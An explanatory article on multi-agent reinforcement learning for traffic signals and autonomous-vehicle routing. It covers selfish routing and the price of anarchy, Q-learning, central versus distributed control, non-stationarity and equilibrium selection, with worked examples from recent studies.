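# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic congestion, and the coordination problems between learners

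## What is a congestion problem, and what does a learning controller do?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers who apply it to road traffic give each traffic light or vehicle its own program, called a learner (or "agent" in the literature). Each learner improves its choices from experience while the others on the same roads do the same. The aim is to reduce delay on existing roads.

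### Two roads and a thousand drivers

A congestion problem arises when many users compete for resources of limited capacity. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) describes each resource by its importance, capacity and current use, and calls it congested once use exceeds capacity. Examples of such resources are traffic lanes, air routes and the links of a communication network. Traffic on a road usually slows gradually as vehicles are added, so traffic theorists describe each road by a function that gives the travel time for any number of vehicles on it.

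The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers want to get from A to B and can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it is very fast when nearly empty and as slow as the wide road when all 1,000 drivers use it.

Suppose 899 drivers have chosen the narrow road and one more is deciding. The narrow road will take this driver 0.9 minutes, six seconds less than the wide one, so a driver who considers only their own travel time will take it. But the extra car also adds a thousandth of a minute to each of the 899 other trips, or about 54 seconds in total (traffic researchers call this the driver's marginal cost). Economists call this effect an externality, which the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) defines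 as a cost or benefit that results from one person's decision and falls on somebody who had no say in it.

Every driver has the same incentive to take the narrow road, so it fills up until all 1,000 are on it. Each trip now takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because the wide road also takes 1 minute. A pattern of routes with this property is called a user equilibrium, which is the traffic version of a Nash equilibrium in game theory.

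A planner who could assign the routes would do it differently. With x drivers on the narrow road, the total travel time in minutes is

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1

and this is smallest at x = 500. Half the drivers then need 30 seconds and the other half 1 minute, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750 driver-minutes. The pattern with the lowest total travel time is the system optimum. In this example nobody is worse off than before, and still the pattern would not last if drivers were free to choose: anyone on the wide road could cut the trip to about half by moving over. In other networks the optimum asks for real sacrifices. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, note that it may require some travellers to take routes that are less favourable for them.

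The ratio between the two totals, 1,000/750 or 4/3, is the price of anarchy. If a network has several equilibria, the ratio uses the worst one. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999 and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that if the travel time on every road is a linear function of the traffic on it, the price of anarchy is never higher than the 4/3 in Pigou's network, whatever the network's size or layout.

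This result depends on travel time rising linearly with traffic. If the narrow road's travel time rose with the fourth power of its load, the ratio would be about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a weaker guarantee that holds for any travel time that rises continuously with traffic. Selfish drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend under an optimal plan. Both theorems assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and can compare travel times exactly. Roughgarden and Tardos call these assumptions unrealistic and go on to relax them.

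The same paper works through another classic example, the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes everybody slower. One unit of traffic can take either of two routes. Each route consists of a road that always takes 1 minute and a road whose travel time in minutes equals the share of traffic on it. The traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 1.5 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two load-dependent roads. Each driver has a reason to take it, so everyone ends up on both load-dependent roads and every trip takes 2 minutes. The system optimum is still 1.5 minutes, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

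User equilibrium and system optimum are useful benchmarks for judging learned controllers. If 1,000 programs on Pigou's roads each learned perfectly to shorten their own vehicle's trip, their total travel time would be 1,000 driver-minutes, the same as for selfish human drivers. Saving the 250 driver-minutes needed to reach the system optimum takes more than good learning, for instance a reward that counts other people's time.

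### One learner at one junction

Reinforcement learning is easiest to understand with a single learner, such as one that controls the lights at a lone junction. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that all such methods share. The learner receives an observation, perhaps the length of each queue, and selects an action, such as giving green to the north–south road. The traffic moves, and the learner receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Then the loop repeats. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the learner's policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

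The designer chooses the reward, but nobody tells the learner which action would have been right, so it has to find out by trying. It must balance exploiting the action that has worked best so far against exploring others that may turn out better. A common compromise is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. Malialis and colleagues start with a 5 per cent chance of a random action in one of their experiments and reduce it as training goes on.

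Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind and the ancestor of many used in traffic. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: an estimate of all the reward that will follow from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

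Suppose a traffic light's reward is minus the number of cars waiting, with learning rate α = 0.2 and discount factor γ = 0.9. The north–south queue is long, and the current estimate for giving it green is −10. The light gives it green, and afterwards 4 cars are waiting at the junction, so r = −4. The best action in the new state has an estimate of −5. This outcome gives a value of −4 + 0.9 × (−5) = −8.5, which is 1.5 higher than the current estimate. The learner moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards that value, to −10 + 0.2 × 1.5 = −9.7. It moves only part of the way because a single outcome is partly luck; fewer cars than usual may have arrived.

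These estimates converge on the correct values for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A table can hold the estimates when there are few states, but realistic traffic has far too many, so most current systems use a neural network that estimates Q from the observation. Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from values, making an action more probable when it has led to higher reward than usual.

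When a learner makes one decision and then sees the final result, there is no next state, so the update becomes a running average. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learned route choice, models human commuters this way. A driver's new expected travel time for a route is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest travel time. A driver who expected Pigou's narrow road to take 0.60 minutes, but needed 1.00, will expect 0.68 minutes the next day.

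### Many learners on the same roads

The standard model for several learners is a Markov game. At each step the road network is in some state s, and each of n learners picks an action. The probability of the next state s′ depends on the current state and all the actions, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each learner then receives its own reward, which also depends on everyone's actions. Pigou's roads are a small Markov game with one state, two actions and 1,000 players. The rewards may be identical, so that all learners share one goal, or they may conflict, as when each vehicle is rewarded for keeping its own trip short.

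In traffic, each learner acts on an observation that covers only part of the state s, so two situations that call for different actions can look the same to it. A light has detectors on its own approaches and perhaps data from its neighbours, and a car has less. Route choice is further complicated because vehicles do not all decide at once. Akman and colleagues use a turn-based version of the game, in which vehicles choose in order of departure and later ones can take account of earlier choices.

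Designs differ in how much each learner takes the others into account. An independent learner treats all the others as part of its environment. It can run ordinary Q-learning, which takes little computation, but its environment shifts as the others learn (non-stationarity). A joint-action learner estimates a value for every combination of all the learners' actions. This removes some of the guesswork, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners. Nine junctions with eight possible settings each have 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations for every state of the traffic. Malialis and colleagues ruled out joint-action learners for this reason, since they wanted methods that work for up to 1,000 learners.

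Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise, and according to Donatus and colleagues it is now the dominant arrangement. During training, the software uses information about all learners, such as the full state of a simulated city. Afterwards, each learner acts only on its own observations, so nothing on the street depends on a central computer. The URB benchmark includes two algorithms of this type. MAPPO uses a shared network called a critic, which evaluates the learners' situation from global information during training and is not used afterwards. QMIX trains a network that combines the learners' separate value estimates into one for the group. The benchmark's two independent methods, IQL and IPPO, are similar but have no shared network.

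### Lights, routes and speeds

A learner can sit in three places in a road system, and the task looks quite different in each.

At a traffic light, the learner typically observes queue lengths or waiting times and sets the signal timing, as Donatus and colleagues describe. It usually does this by choosing a phase, which is a set of movements through the junction that have a green light at the same time. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a simulated three-by-three grid of junctions. Each light observes 64 numbers about nearby traffic, including the distance and speed of the closest vehicles, the density and mean speed in each lane, and the share of vehicles at a standstill. It then chooses one of eight phases. The reward increases with the mean speed of traffic and decreases with the length of the queues. All nine lights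 share one policy, trained on their combined experience, and each light applies it to its own observation.

A learner can also choose a vehicle's route. The vehicle is then an autonomous vehicle (AV) in the sense that software chooses its route, whether or not a person drives it. In the set-up of Psarou and colleagues, the learner observes the vehicle's origin, destination and departure time, along with an estimate of the travel time on each route, based on vehicles that left earlier on the same trip. Before the vehicle departs, the learner picks one route from a short fixed list (four routes in URB's experiments). The simplest reward is the negative of the vehicle's own travel time. Designers can also include the average travel time of a fleet or of all traffic, or a term for the delay the vehicle causes others. The choice of reward determines whether the vehicle behaves selfishly.

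Third, a learner can control a vehicle's speed. It observes the vehicle's current speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and how fast that gap is closing. Many times a minute, it accelerates or brakes by some amount, or sets a target speed. The reward usually favours fast, smooth traffic and penalises hard braking or gaps that are too short. Such a vehicle is also called an AV, though the learner may not control its route.

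### Simulated streets and simulated days

Learners need thousands of attempts, and many are bad because the learner has to explore. No city would accept that on its roads, so training happens almost entirely in software. The usual tool is a microscopic simulator, which represents each vehicle separately. The most common in this field is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that can load real street maps. At each small time step, SUMO calculates every vehicle's new speed from a car-following rule, based mainly on the gap to the vehicle ahead, checks whether the vehicle should change lane, and moves it along. Delays arise from cars braking behind other cars and waiting at red lights, so the user doesn't have to supply a formula like x/1000. Through a programming interface, a learner can read queues or speeds while the simulation runs and send back its action.

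The detail makes training slow. Akman and colleagues needed roughly 150 hours for a single QMIX training run on a network of the German city of Ingolstadt with about a thousand drivers. A run on the network of St. Arnoult, a small French town, took about 15 hours.

Researchers divide training into episodes, each a complete run after which the simulation restarts. For traffic lights, an episode is often about an hour of traffic and contains hundreds of decisions. In route choice, it usually represents one day of commuting. Each vehicle makes one trip, at the same time and between the same two points as the day before, and its travel time is known only on arrival. One episode therefore yields one decision and one reward per vehicle. Human commuters also learn their routes day by day, which makes it natural to simulate them alongside learning vehicles. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues,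 2025) provides a software framework for doing so, and URB runs on it.

In URB, each day consists only of the trips that start within a single half-hour. Simulated humans first commute for 200 days until their habits settle. Learners then take over route choice for 40 per cent of the vehicles, and the remaining humans stop adapting. The learners train for 6,000 further episodes, which at one per day would take more than sixteen years on a real road.

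## Why use many learners instead of one central controller?

Most researchers give each junction its own learner, usually because the number of possible combinations of light settings grows exponentially with the number of junctions. A single learner controlling the whole city would still have advantages. It would observe every queue, set every light and receive one reward for the whole network, and no other learners would interfere with it.

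### Counting the choices

In a grid of 16 junctions with eight phases each, a central controller that sets every junction at once has 8¹⁶ joint choices, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If each decision lasts ten seconds, trying every joint choice once would take about 90 million years of simulated traffic. Sixteen separate learners choose among eight phases each, so together they have 128 values to estimate for each traffic state.

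A central learner can struggle even with a small road network. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Deep RL Approach for Traffic Signal Control* (2023), a central learner for four junctions had 1,296 joint choices, while separate learners had 24 choices in total. The central learner, which used Q-learning with a neural network, had not converged after 500 rounds of training. The paper's decentralised method learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of junctions.

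A central controller has to compare all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations only if it learns a value for each one, as ordinary Q-learning does. A central policy network can instead take in the traffic on all roads and output a separate choice for each junction, which needs only 16 × 8 = 128 outputs. It still has to discover by trial which combinations work well, and a single reward for the whole road network gives it little guidance.

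### Distance, communication and failure

Another argument for separate learners is that most effects of a traffic light are local, so a learner that knows only the nearby traffic can observe most of what its light affects. A change of phase acts first on the queues at that junction. The cars it releases need about 50 seconds to reach a junction 700 metres away at 50 km/h, and some turn off before they get there. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds the assumption of local effects into its learners by scaling down the observations and rewards that come from other junctions. The assumption is weakest in heavy traffic, when a queue can fill a whole road and block the junction behind it.

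A central controller needs fresh measurements from every road before each decision, and Chu and colleagues expected this communication to cause long delays and frequent failures in a large network. Their argument doesn't rule out central training, which happens offline, and they had no objection to using a network-wide reward there. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) trains the lights centrally, then lets each one see only its own junction and the adjacent ones.

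A central computer is also a single point of failure, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) criticises a design in which a global controller coordinates regional ones, because it saves little communication and the system still breaks down if somebody attacks the global controller.

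Federated learning uses a central computer without depending on it from minute to minute. In *Federated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025), each light trains a neural network on its own traffic and sends only the network's parameters to a server. The server combines the parameters from many lights and sends the result back. Averaging across all lights works poorly when junctions differ a lot, so the paper tests two alternatives, averaging within groups of similar lights and computing a separate mixture of parameters for each light.

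Finally, Malialis and colleagues note that the learners may have different designers and owners, so communication between them is sometimes undesirable or impossible. Even when the owners are willing to share information, messages can take substantial resources to send, and they can be corrupted or lost.

Many learners are still hard to deploy. Malialis and colleagues name three obstacles in real congestion problems: learning time, scalability, and coordination without communication. A system that learns too slowly may be useless in practice, however well it eventually performs. No company will be interested in a method that cannot handle the exponential growth in states and actions. Learners that cannot communicate must still avoid crowding the same road, which they try to achieve through the design of the reward (resource abstraction). Slow learning and poor scalability would affect a central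 controller at least as much, but coordination becomes a problem only when control is divided.

### The case for a single controller

*Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Zeng and Yu, November 2025) and *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (Li, Niu and Yu, November 2025) argue that dividing traffic signal control among many learners was a mistake. They consider it by nature a single-agent problem, because one control centre runs the lights and can monitor every road in its area and coordinate every junction. They contrast traffic signals with drones and automated guided vehicles.

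On this view, multi-agent methods create the difficulties they are then designed to solve. Each learner sees only part of the network and needs messages to find out about the rest. Its surroundings also keep changing because its neighbours are learning, which makes training unstable. A single learner avoids these problems, as well as the need to work out how much each light contributed to a shared result. It could also get the data it needs, because ride-hailing cars and users of navigation apps can supply live positions for 10 to 30 per cent of the vehicles on a network. Such data normally pass through central servers anyway, which somewhat weakens the communication argument.

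The controllers in both papers change one junction at a time to keep the number of actions small. At each step, the learner picks a junction and lengthens the north–south share of its green time by two seconds, shortens it by two seconds or leaves it unchanged. This gives 3M actions for M junctions, whereas adjusting all of them at once would give 3ᴹ. For 25 junctions, that is 75 actions instead of about 850 billion. The learner observes an M × M table with each junction's signal setting on the diagonal and the queue on each connecting road in the other cells. It learns with DreamerV3, an algorithm that builds a predictive model of its environment and trains on sequences generated by that model, so it needs fewer simulator runs. Training finished within 48 hours on one workstation.

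Li, Zeng and Yu tested the controller in SUMO, on an artificial network with 80 road segments. Average travel time fell to 63 per cent of its level under a fixed signal plan. Queues repeatedly exceeded 50 vehicles under the fixed plan but stayed below 40 with the learner. This is good evidence that one learner can handle a region of this size. However, the test compared the learner only with the fixed plan, which is easy to beat because it never reacts to traffic, so it does not show whether one learner performs better than many.

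Li, Niu and Yu trained the same kind of controller on fixed demand and then varied the demand by 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They conclude that performance was stable even at 30 per cent. This contradicts their discussion of the results, where they write that queues grew longer as the variation increased and that the model had difficulty keeping traffic stable.

Changing one junction at a time also means that each light is adjusted rarely. In the November papers, the learner acts once per 100-second signal cycle, or 144 times in a four-hour run. Spread over 25 junctions, that is an average of fewer than six small changes each. With 300 junctions, each light would change about once every eight hours on average. *Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version from March, gives the size of the region as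 25 junctions. In that version, the researchers recognised the risk of a slow response and let the learner act every 25 seconds. The March version reports the same 63 per cent, so it is unclear which settings produced that figure. The researchers plan to try networks with hundreds of junctions, where the delay would matter much more.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one learner with several on a simulated road with three junctions. Every 17 seconds, each junction could keep its current phase or switch. In one setup, a central controller observed all the traffic and received a reward based on all the queues. In the other, three independent learners each observed only their own junction and were rewarded only for that junction. The central controller had the shortest travel times at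 every demand level compared, but the independent learners were only slightly slower.

Three junctions with two options each give only eight joint choices, which is about as easy as central control gets. Its advantage was still small, which suggests that separate learners lose little on a simple road. The advantage may be larger on more complicated networks. *PyTSC* (2024), a software platform for comparing such methods, found shorter queues with centralised algorithms on complex networks, but hardly any difference in travel time on a two-by-two grid. These algorithms may have been centralised only during training, with the lights still acting separately.

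Song and colleagues also trained a single policy that all three junctions shared. It did worse as traffic along the main road increased, because the middle junction plays a different role from the outer two. But the researchers could copy it to a road with 13 junctions without retraining, which they could not do with the central controller because its inputs and outputs are fixed for three junctions. When the junctions were 700 metres apart, about 57 per cent of vehicles passed all 13 lights without stopping, although the lights exchanged no messages. The figure would have been about 39 per cent if each light had stopped cars independently at the rate measured for a single junction.

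### Regional controllers and citywide guidance

Many designs fall between one central controller and completely separate learners. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) divides the road network into regions, using simulator runs to group junctions whose queues depend strongly on each other. All lights in a region train one shared neural network on their pooled experience. After training, each light uses that network to make its own decisions, at its own times.

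Each light's reward combines the queue at its own junction with conditions around it. One version, OneHop, adds the queues at adjacent junctions in the same region. The other, RegionWide, adds the region's average queue, the share of its roads with severe queues, the share of its lights on yellow and the flow across its boundary. Each light also observes either its neighbours or the whole region, so it still needs current data from other junctions when it runs, but only from those in its own region.

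Rezaali and colleagues tested both versions in SUMO on a grid with 21 signals. They compared these versions with learners that use only local information and with actuated lights, which extend a green phase as long as detectors register approaching cars. The table shows the average waiting time per vehicle, in seconds, for three of the six demand patterns.

| Controller | Light demand | Heavy demand | Heaviest demand |
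|---|---|---|---|
| RegionWide | 38 | 65 | 76 |
| OneHop | 28 | 68 | 95 |
| Shared regional policy, local information only | 32 | 73 | 94 |
| Separate learners, local information only | 36 | 67 | 400 |
| Actuated lights, no learning | 34 | 76 | 91 |

These results fit the argument from local effects quite well. In light traffic, information from adjacent junctions is enough, and averages over a whole region make things worse. In the heaviest traffic, queues spread from junction to junction and the regional view is clearly best. The 400 seconds for separate learners needs some caution, because the result varied widely between the ten runs (standard deviation 214 seconds) and these learners were within about two seconds of RegionWide under the other two heavy patterns. The paper also states that every learning method beat actuated lights throughout, but its own figures contradict this. The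 comparison did not include a central controller for all 21 signals, so the single-agent argument remains untested here too.

*HALO* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps one central component but gives it a much smaller job. A global policy receives summaries of the traffic in each part of the city and, every ten steps, broadcasts a short list of numbers describing conditions across the network. Each light uses these numbers, its own observations and those of its four nearest neighbours to choose its phase. Because the global policy never chooses phases, it doesn't have to consider combinations of phases across all the junctions, and each additional junction adds only a fixed amount of work.

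The global policy also sets targets for total waiting time and total queue length. It forecasts both and subtracts a small margin from each. If the forecast is 5,000 queuing cars and the margin is 200, the target is 4,800. During training, the lights receive a penalty for any excess over the target. Without the margin, they could avoid the penalty just by matching the forecast.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated road network modelled on Manhattan, with 2,668 traffic signals and traffic based on taxi records. They used three demand patterns: the transition into rush hour, bad weather and a holiday rush. Average travel time was 1.8 to 6.8 per cent lower than with the best competing method for each pattern, and average delay was 2.6 to 5.0 per cent lower. Travel time was 30 to 39 per cent lower than with fully independent learners. Computing one decision step for the whole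 city took 6.4 milliseconds, well within the ten seconds that each phase lasts. Removing the broadcast guidance signal reduced performance and made training slower and less stable.

The paper's claim that the benefit grows with the size of the network is less convincing, because travel time fell by 7.3 per cent on a grid of just 25 junctions, more than under any of the three Manhattan patterns. The lights also still depend partly on the centre, since they learn to act with the broadcast as one of their inputs and may do worse if it stops.

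### Lights and cars

A city that owns its traffic lights can train them all together, give them a common reward, copy one policy to every junction or put a whole district under a single learner, and it can switch arrangements later. Using many learners is therefore a design choice for the city. Separate learners might be unavoidable only where a road crosses from one authority's area into another's. The evidence so far favours sharing at least some information between learners when traffic is heavy.

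A company can put its own fleet under one controller, but it cannot read a competitor's data, choose the competitor's reward or direct the competitor's cars. On Pigou's two roads, a single controller of all 1,000 cars could send 500 down each road and save 250 driver-minutes. Suppose instead that ten companies own 100 cars each, and every company starts with 50 cars on each road. If one company moved a car from the wide road to the narrow one, that car would save about 30 seconds, the company's other cars on the narrow road would lose 3 seconds in total, and its competitors' cars would lose 27 seconds in total.

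## Why is learning harder when everyone else is learning too?

If ten competing companies keep adjusting their cars' routes, the travel times each has learned go out of date, because those times depended on the routes the other nine were using. Traffic lights that learn have the same problem, called non-stationarity, even when they all belong to one city.

### What one learner experiences

In a Markov game, the probability of the next state depends on everyone's actions, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). This function describes the roads and the vehicles on them, and it stays fixed. But learner 1 chooses only a₁. The other actions come from the other learners' policies, where πⱼ(aⱼ | s) is the probability that learner j takes action aⱼ in state s. If the others choose independently of one another, the probability that learner 1 faces after its own action is

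P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) · π₂(a₂ | s) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s)

where the sum runs over every combination of the others' actions. It is a weighted average, and the other learners' policies are the weights. When an update shifts those weights, P₁ generally changes, although nobody has touched the roads. The same holds for the average reward that learner 1 can expect.

Suppose a traffic light is about to give green to a side street. The probability that a long queue will have formed on the main road by its next decision is 0.9 if the light upstream releases its main-road traffic in the meantime, and 0.2 if it doesn't. Early in training, the upstream light releases traffic in this situation 30 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of a long queue is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Some weeks later, the upstream light has learned to release traffic 80 per cent of the time.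 The probability is now 0.76, so serving the side street may no longer be the right choice. If the first light changes its policy in response, the probabilities the upstream light faces change as well.

If the upstream light randomly released traffic 30 per cent of the time forever, its neighbour could learn the correct average. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the drift instead to the other agents' structured learning, which a learner cannot average out like white noise. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, add that the other agents' choices probably depend on the history of play. If so, the current state is no longer enough to predict the next one, and the Markov property that gives Markov games their name fails.

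### What breaks

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Claus and Boutilier (1998) pointed out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that this guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at the same time, though Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

The guarantee also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, which makes a learner slow to notice change. Suppose a driver estimates a road's travel time as the plain average of 1,000 trips, from when the road took 10 minutes. If other vehicles then crowd onto the road and it takes 15 minutes, the driver needs another 1,000 trips before the estimate reaches 12.5. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, the estimate passes 12.5 after four trips, but it never settles, because every unusually fast or slow trip moves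 it by a fifth of the difference between that trip's time and the estimate.

Stored experience also becomes outdated. Most versions of Q-learning with neural networks save past steps in a replay memory and train on random samples from it, because simulating traffic takes a lot of computation and this lets them use each step more than once. A saved step records what followed an action under the policies that the other learners had at the time. If half the records at the side street date from before the upstream light changed its policy and half from after, together they give a probability of about 0.59, which is wrong for both the old policy and the new one. A smaller memory discards outdated records sooner but leaves less data to learn from.

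The same problem occurs in communication networks. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) trained a learner to forward data packets, first alone and then with a second learner at another node. With two learners, each kept changing its choice of outgoing link in response to the other.

Exploration also makes learning harder, because one learner's random trials are noise to all the others. If each of n learners explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Matignon and colleagues call the global exploration. If ε is 5 per cent, a learner with nine others around it will find at least one of them exploring 37 per cent of the time, and in a group of 100 learners, at least one is practically certain to be exploring.

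When one learner tries a random action, the others cannot tell it from a change of policy. If they adapt quickly, their own policies shift, which disrupts the learner that was only exploring. Matignon and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle, in which exploration can destroy a good policy that a learner had already found. The usual remedy is to reduce exploration as training goes on, but they found the results so sensitive to the schedule that changing a single setting could turn a successful experiment into a failure.

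The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners still often perform acceptably in practice, although in theory they may fail to converge outside a few special settings. For example, the three independent traffic lights that Song and colleagues trained were only slightly slower than a central controller.

### Several stable outcomes

Learners can also settle on the wrong outcome. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the players must all reach the same one, preferably a good one. This is called the equilibrium selection problem.

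The standard illustration is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. In a traffic version, two neighbouring lights each choose one of three timing plans, A, B or C. Both lights receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The table shows the reward for each combination of plans.

| | Second light: A | Second light: B | Second light: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First light: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
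| **First light: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First light: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is A and A, worth 11. It is an equilibrium because either light would do worse by switching alone. B and B, worth 7, is also an equilibrium.

At the start of training, both lights choose more or less at random, so the first light earns an average reward of −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. Plan A is part of the best joint outcome, but it looks like the worst choice because its average includes the −30 it earns whenever the partner picks B. Both lights drift towards C and earn 5. In time the first light learns that B earns 6 as long as its partner stays with C. Once the first light switches to B, the partner learns that B now earns 7, so it switches too. They then stay at B, because reaching 11 would require both to switch to A at once, and a light that switches alone gets −30.

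Removing non-stationarity does not solve the problem of bad equilibrium selection. If both policies were frozen at B, the environment would be stationary and each light could learn the exact value of all its actions. But neither would gain by switching alone, so they would remain 4 points short of the best outcome.

Better information does not necessarily help learners coordinate. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which also observe their partner's actions. In a simple game with two equally good equilibria, the joint-action learners coordinated only a little faster. They learned the value of each combination of actions, but still chose their own action by its average value, weighted by how often the partner had taken each of its actions. Independent learners estimate roughly the same average. Claus and Boutilier also proved that both types almost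 surely reach some equilibrium in repeated games with a shared reward, provided that exploration decreases suitably over time. They considered this result of limited practical value in complicated games, because the less the learners explore, the longer they take to leave a poor pattern.

Matignon and colleagues ran the climbing game 500 times with each of several algorithms, after tuning the exploration schedules for the best results. Ordinary Q-learning reached the payoff of 11 in 16 per cent of the runs. Distributed Q-learning, an optimistic variant, reached it in every run. It raises an estimate after a good result and ignores bad ones, on the assumption that a payoff of −30 came from a mistake the partner will stop making.

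This optimism works badly when rewards are partly random. When Matignon and colleagues let the reward for B and B vary at random around an average of 7, the optimistic learners kept only the lucky results, overrated B, and found the best outcome in 7 per cent of runs. A milder version called hysteretic Q-learning also learns from bad results, but with a smaller learning rate than for good ones. It found the best outcome in 82 per cent of runs of the same game, but in 0 per cent when all the rewards were random. A learner in traffic faces a similar problem, since a slow trip may be due to another learner's experiment, a lasting change in that learner's policy, or an unlucky red light.

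### Twenty-two drivers and a yield sign

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) looked for these difficulties in about the smallest traffic problem where they could arise. Twenty-two drivers travel between the same two points every day and choose between two routes that cross. Route 0 is slightly shorter, but its vehicles must give way to those on Route 1 at the crossing.

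There are two equilibria. If everybody takes route 0, nobody has to give way and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everybody takes route 1, it lasts 65.9 seconds, and this pattern is stable as well, because a driver who switched to the shorter route alone would have to wait for the others to pass. (One passage of the paper swaps the two, but the group's later work confirms that route 0 is the better one.)

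As in URB, some drivers switch to route-choosing AVs once the simulated humans' habits have settled. Each AV is rewarded for keeping its own trip short. Training lasts 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting.

The task was easy with a single AV, as expected from the formula for P₁, because the other 21 drivers had stopped changing and the one learner faced a stationary environment. The researchers then converted ten of the drivers to AVs and tried seven standard algorithms. IDQN (Q-learning with a neural network), IPPO and ISAC train each vehicle independently, while MAPPO, MASAC, VDN and QMIX share information during training. Only IPPO and MAPPO converged on the better pattern. When the researchers varied the number of AVs, failures began somewhere between three and five learners.

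*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, lists the delay that each AV on this network causes each of the others under one combination of routes. An AV on route 0 lost 21 seconds to one AV on route 1 and 9.6 seconds to another that departed after it did. In this simulation, a vehicle can observe the choices of those that left earlier, but not of those that will leave later and then have priority at the crossing. The same choice can therefore turn out nearly ten seconds slower because of a vehicle it could not observe.

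Psarou and colleagues also checked all 1,024 combinations of routes that ten AVs can choose while the 12 remaining humans stay on route 0. The only equilibrium has every AV on route 0 too, which is also the best outcome for everybody. So with the humans fixed there, the learners had no other equilibrium to get stuck in, but five of the seven algorithms still failed to reach this one in 22 simulated years.

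In the climbing game, plan C attracts learners because it never turns out very badly, even though it is not part of any equilibrium. Route 1 probably attracts vehicles for a similar reason. A vehicle with priority is fairly safe from the others' experiments, while route 0 is fast only if most of the others take it too.

In those runs the humans never reconsidered their routes. Psarou and colleagues also ran tests in which the humans kept adapting while the AVs learned. MAPPO had averaged 54.0 seconds in the better case, close to the optimum, but with adapting humans the average rose to 72.3 seconds, more than six seconds worse than the bad equilibrium. The drivers would have arrived sooner if all 22 had taken the longer road every day.

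### How far the result carries

Psarou and colleagues designed the network to expose the problem, and it is in some ways harsher than a real road. On Pigou's narrow road, an extra car delays each of the others by a thousandth of a minute, while in this network one car can delay another by 21 seconds. A city has far more learners, but most of them hardly affect each other, so the threshold of three to five learners is specific to this crossing.

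Other simplifications make the task easier. The same vehicles leave at the same times every day, there are only two routes, and in the basic runs identical choices always lead to identical travel times. Failure under such conditions is more worrying than failure in a complicated city. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026), which includes the lead author's summary of the revised study, reports that the learners no longer converged on the optimum, even after extensive training, once traffic and departure times varied.

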